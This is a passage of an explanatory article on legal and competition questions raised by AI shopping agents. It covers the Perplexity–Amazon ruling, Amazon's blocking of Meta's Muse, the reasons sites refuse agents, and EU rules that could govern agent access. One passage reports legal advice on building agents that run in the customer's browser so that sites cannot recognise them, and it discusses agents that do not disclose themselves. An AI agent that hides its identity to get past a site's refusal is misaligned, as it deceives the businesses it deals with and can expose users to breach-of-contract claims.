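The court also did not adopt Perplexity's view that a user's agent has the user's rights. It found that the customer makes the visit, but a shop can set conditions on a customer's right to enter. The court stated in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

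Those terms may bind the customer more than they bind Perplexity. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's rules on agents cover the users who deploy them, not the companies that make them. If Nadia sent an undisclosed agent to Amazon, she could be the one in breach of contract, though she may not know what her agent puts in its headers. Amazon might hesitate to sue its customers, but it could close their accounts.

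Contract claims can succeed even when hacking claims fail. LinkedIn lost an appeal against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles, when the Ninth Circuit held that the copying was probably not hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

The ruling also gives developers a reason to build agents that sites can't easily recognise. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor advise operators to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. An agent built this way works in the customer's own browser, where its requests look like the customer's. An agent that runs in its operator's data centre is easier for a site to identify, but its operator is more exposed to a hacking claim.

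### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta's Muse is one of the exposed agents because it runs a browser in the cloud. Amazon began blocking it on 20 September 2026, and customers who had sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking Amazon's conditions. According to Constantin, Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had already said at the launch that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon managed to block Muse even though, according to Amazon, the agent didn't identify itself. Identification adds more to a small restaurant's power to refuse agents than to Amazon's, because the restaurant needs an agent's cooperation to shut it out, while a large company with good detection does not.

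Amazon's spokesperson said that agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared them with food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement. The comparison is partly fair, because a restaurant may have good reasons not to want a middleman. But a delivery app can list a restaurant's competitors instead, and Amazon is much larger than any restaurant, with the highest sales of any company in the world.

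An agent also loses more by identifying itself when a site is certain to refuse it. Amazon had already told Perplexity that its products weren't welcome, so if Perplexity had identified the Assistant, Amazon would have blocked it and Perplexity would have gained nothing.

### Three reasons for refusing an agent

A site may refuse an agent because it causes trouble, because it won't pay, or because it competes with the site. These reasons deserve different treatment, and one way to tell them apart is to ask what the agent would have to change to be let in.

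| Reason | Example | What would get the agent in |
|---|---|---|
| Load or abuse | It checks for a cancelled table every two seconds | Slowing down or fixing the fault |
| No payment | It won't pay a publisher's price for each page | Paying |
| Rivalry | A shop with its own agent refuses everyone else's | Nothing, unless it stops competing |

Amazon has its own agent, Rufus. EFF argues that Rufus shows only products sold on Amazon, while Perplexity's Comet can compare prices across shops, and that Comet becomes much less useful if it has to leave Amazon out. Amazon told the trial court in January 2026 that its agent differs from Perplexity's and that the comparison is a distraction, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

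Customers can pay much more when companies keep comparison tools out. EFF, writing in support of Perplexity, cites an estimate by the legal scholar Charles Duan that weaker comparison of air fares let airlines raise some prices by more than 20% and cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year. That is one scholar's estimate for one industry, but any large shop has the same incentive to keep comparison tools out.

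Amazon's objections to Comet and Muse combine concerns about abuse with complaints that may reflect competition. An operator could address Amazon's concern about stored passwords by handling them differently. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, which an agent that compares shops could hardly avoid. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether, rather than meet a set of conditions. That looks more like refusing a rival, but it isn't proof, because a company that distrusts an agent's security might ask for the same thing. Better evidence would be a published list of requirements and Amazon's response to a competing agent that met them.

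A site can also disguise a refusal as a price or a security requirement. It can keep a rival out by charging £1,000 a page, or by reporting a new security fault each time the rival fixes the last one.

### Rules that could tell them apart

A business can generally choose whom it deals with. American competition law makes few exceptions, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court was wary of forcing even a monopolist to help its rivals. Perplexity would have to show that Amazon dominates a market and that one of the exceptions applies.

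European law is more promising. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an Italian energy company's app for finding charging points work with Android Auto, Google's system for cars. The court held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to others may break competition law by refusing a new app, even if the app could survive without the platform. The company can defend a refusal by showing that the app would endanger the platform's security or that the connection is technically impossible. This comes close to a rule that lets companies refuse access because of abuse but limits their freedom to refuse rivals. But Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps, and a court might not see a shop's website as that kind of platform.

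The EU's Digital Markets Act applies special rules to certain services, including Amazon's marketplace. Customers can have their data passed continuously to another company they choose, which could give Nadia's agent a list of her past orders. The rules don't give the agent a right to place new orders.

Disabled customers may have a separate argument against blocking agents under the European Accessibility Act, which has required most online shops to be accessible since June 2025. A customer who can use a shop only through an agent could claim that blocking the agent shuts her out, though the act doesn't mention agents and the claim would be new.

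Operators have weak rights of appeal when their agents are excluded. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge many decisions by online platforms, but these are mainly decisions about content the users have posted. An operator has no general right to learn why a site turned its agent away or why a network left the agent off its list.

The nearest model is in banking. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer can let another company see her account or start payments from it. The company has to identify itself to the bank. In return, the bank must not discriminate against its requests, and can deny it access only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use. The bank must normally tell the customer why and report the refusal to the regulator.

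If a similar rule covered very large shops, Nadia's agent would have to identify itself to Amazon, but Amazon would need a reason to refuse it. Small restaurants could stay exempt, since customers can easily book elsewhere. The rule would remove much of Perplexity's reason to hide the Assistant. But it would not help every small developer. Companies need a national regulator's approval to benefit from the banking rule, so agents would still depend on being on a list, and a public authority would decide which ones were included.
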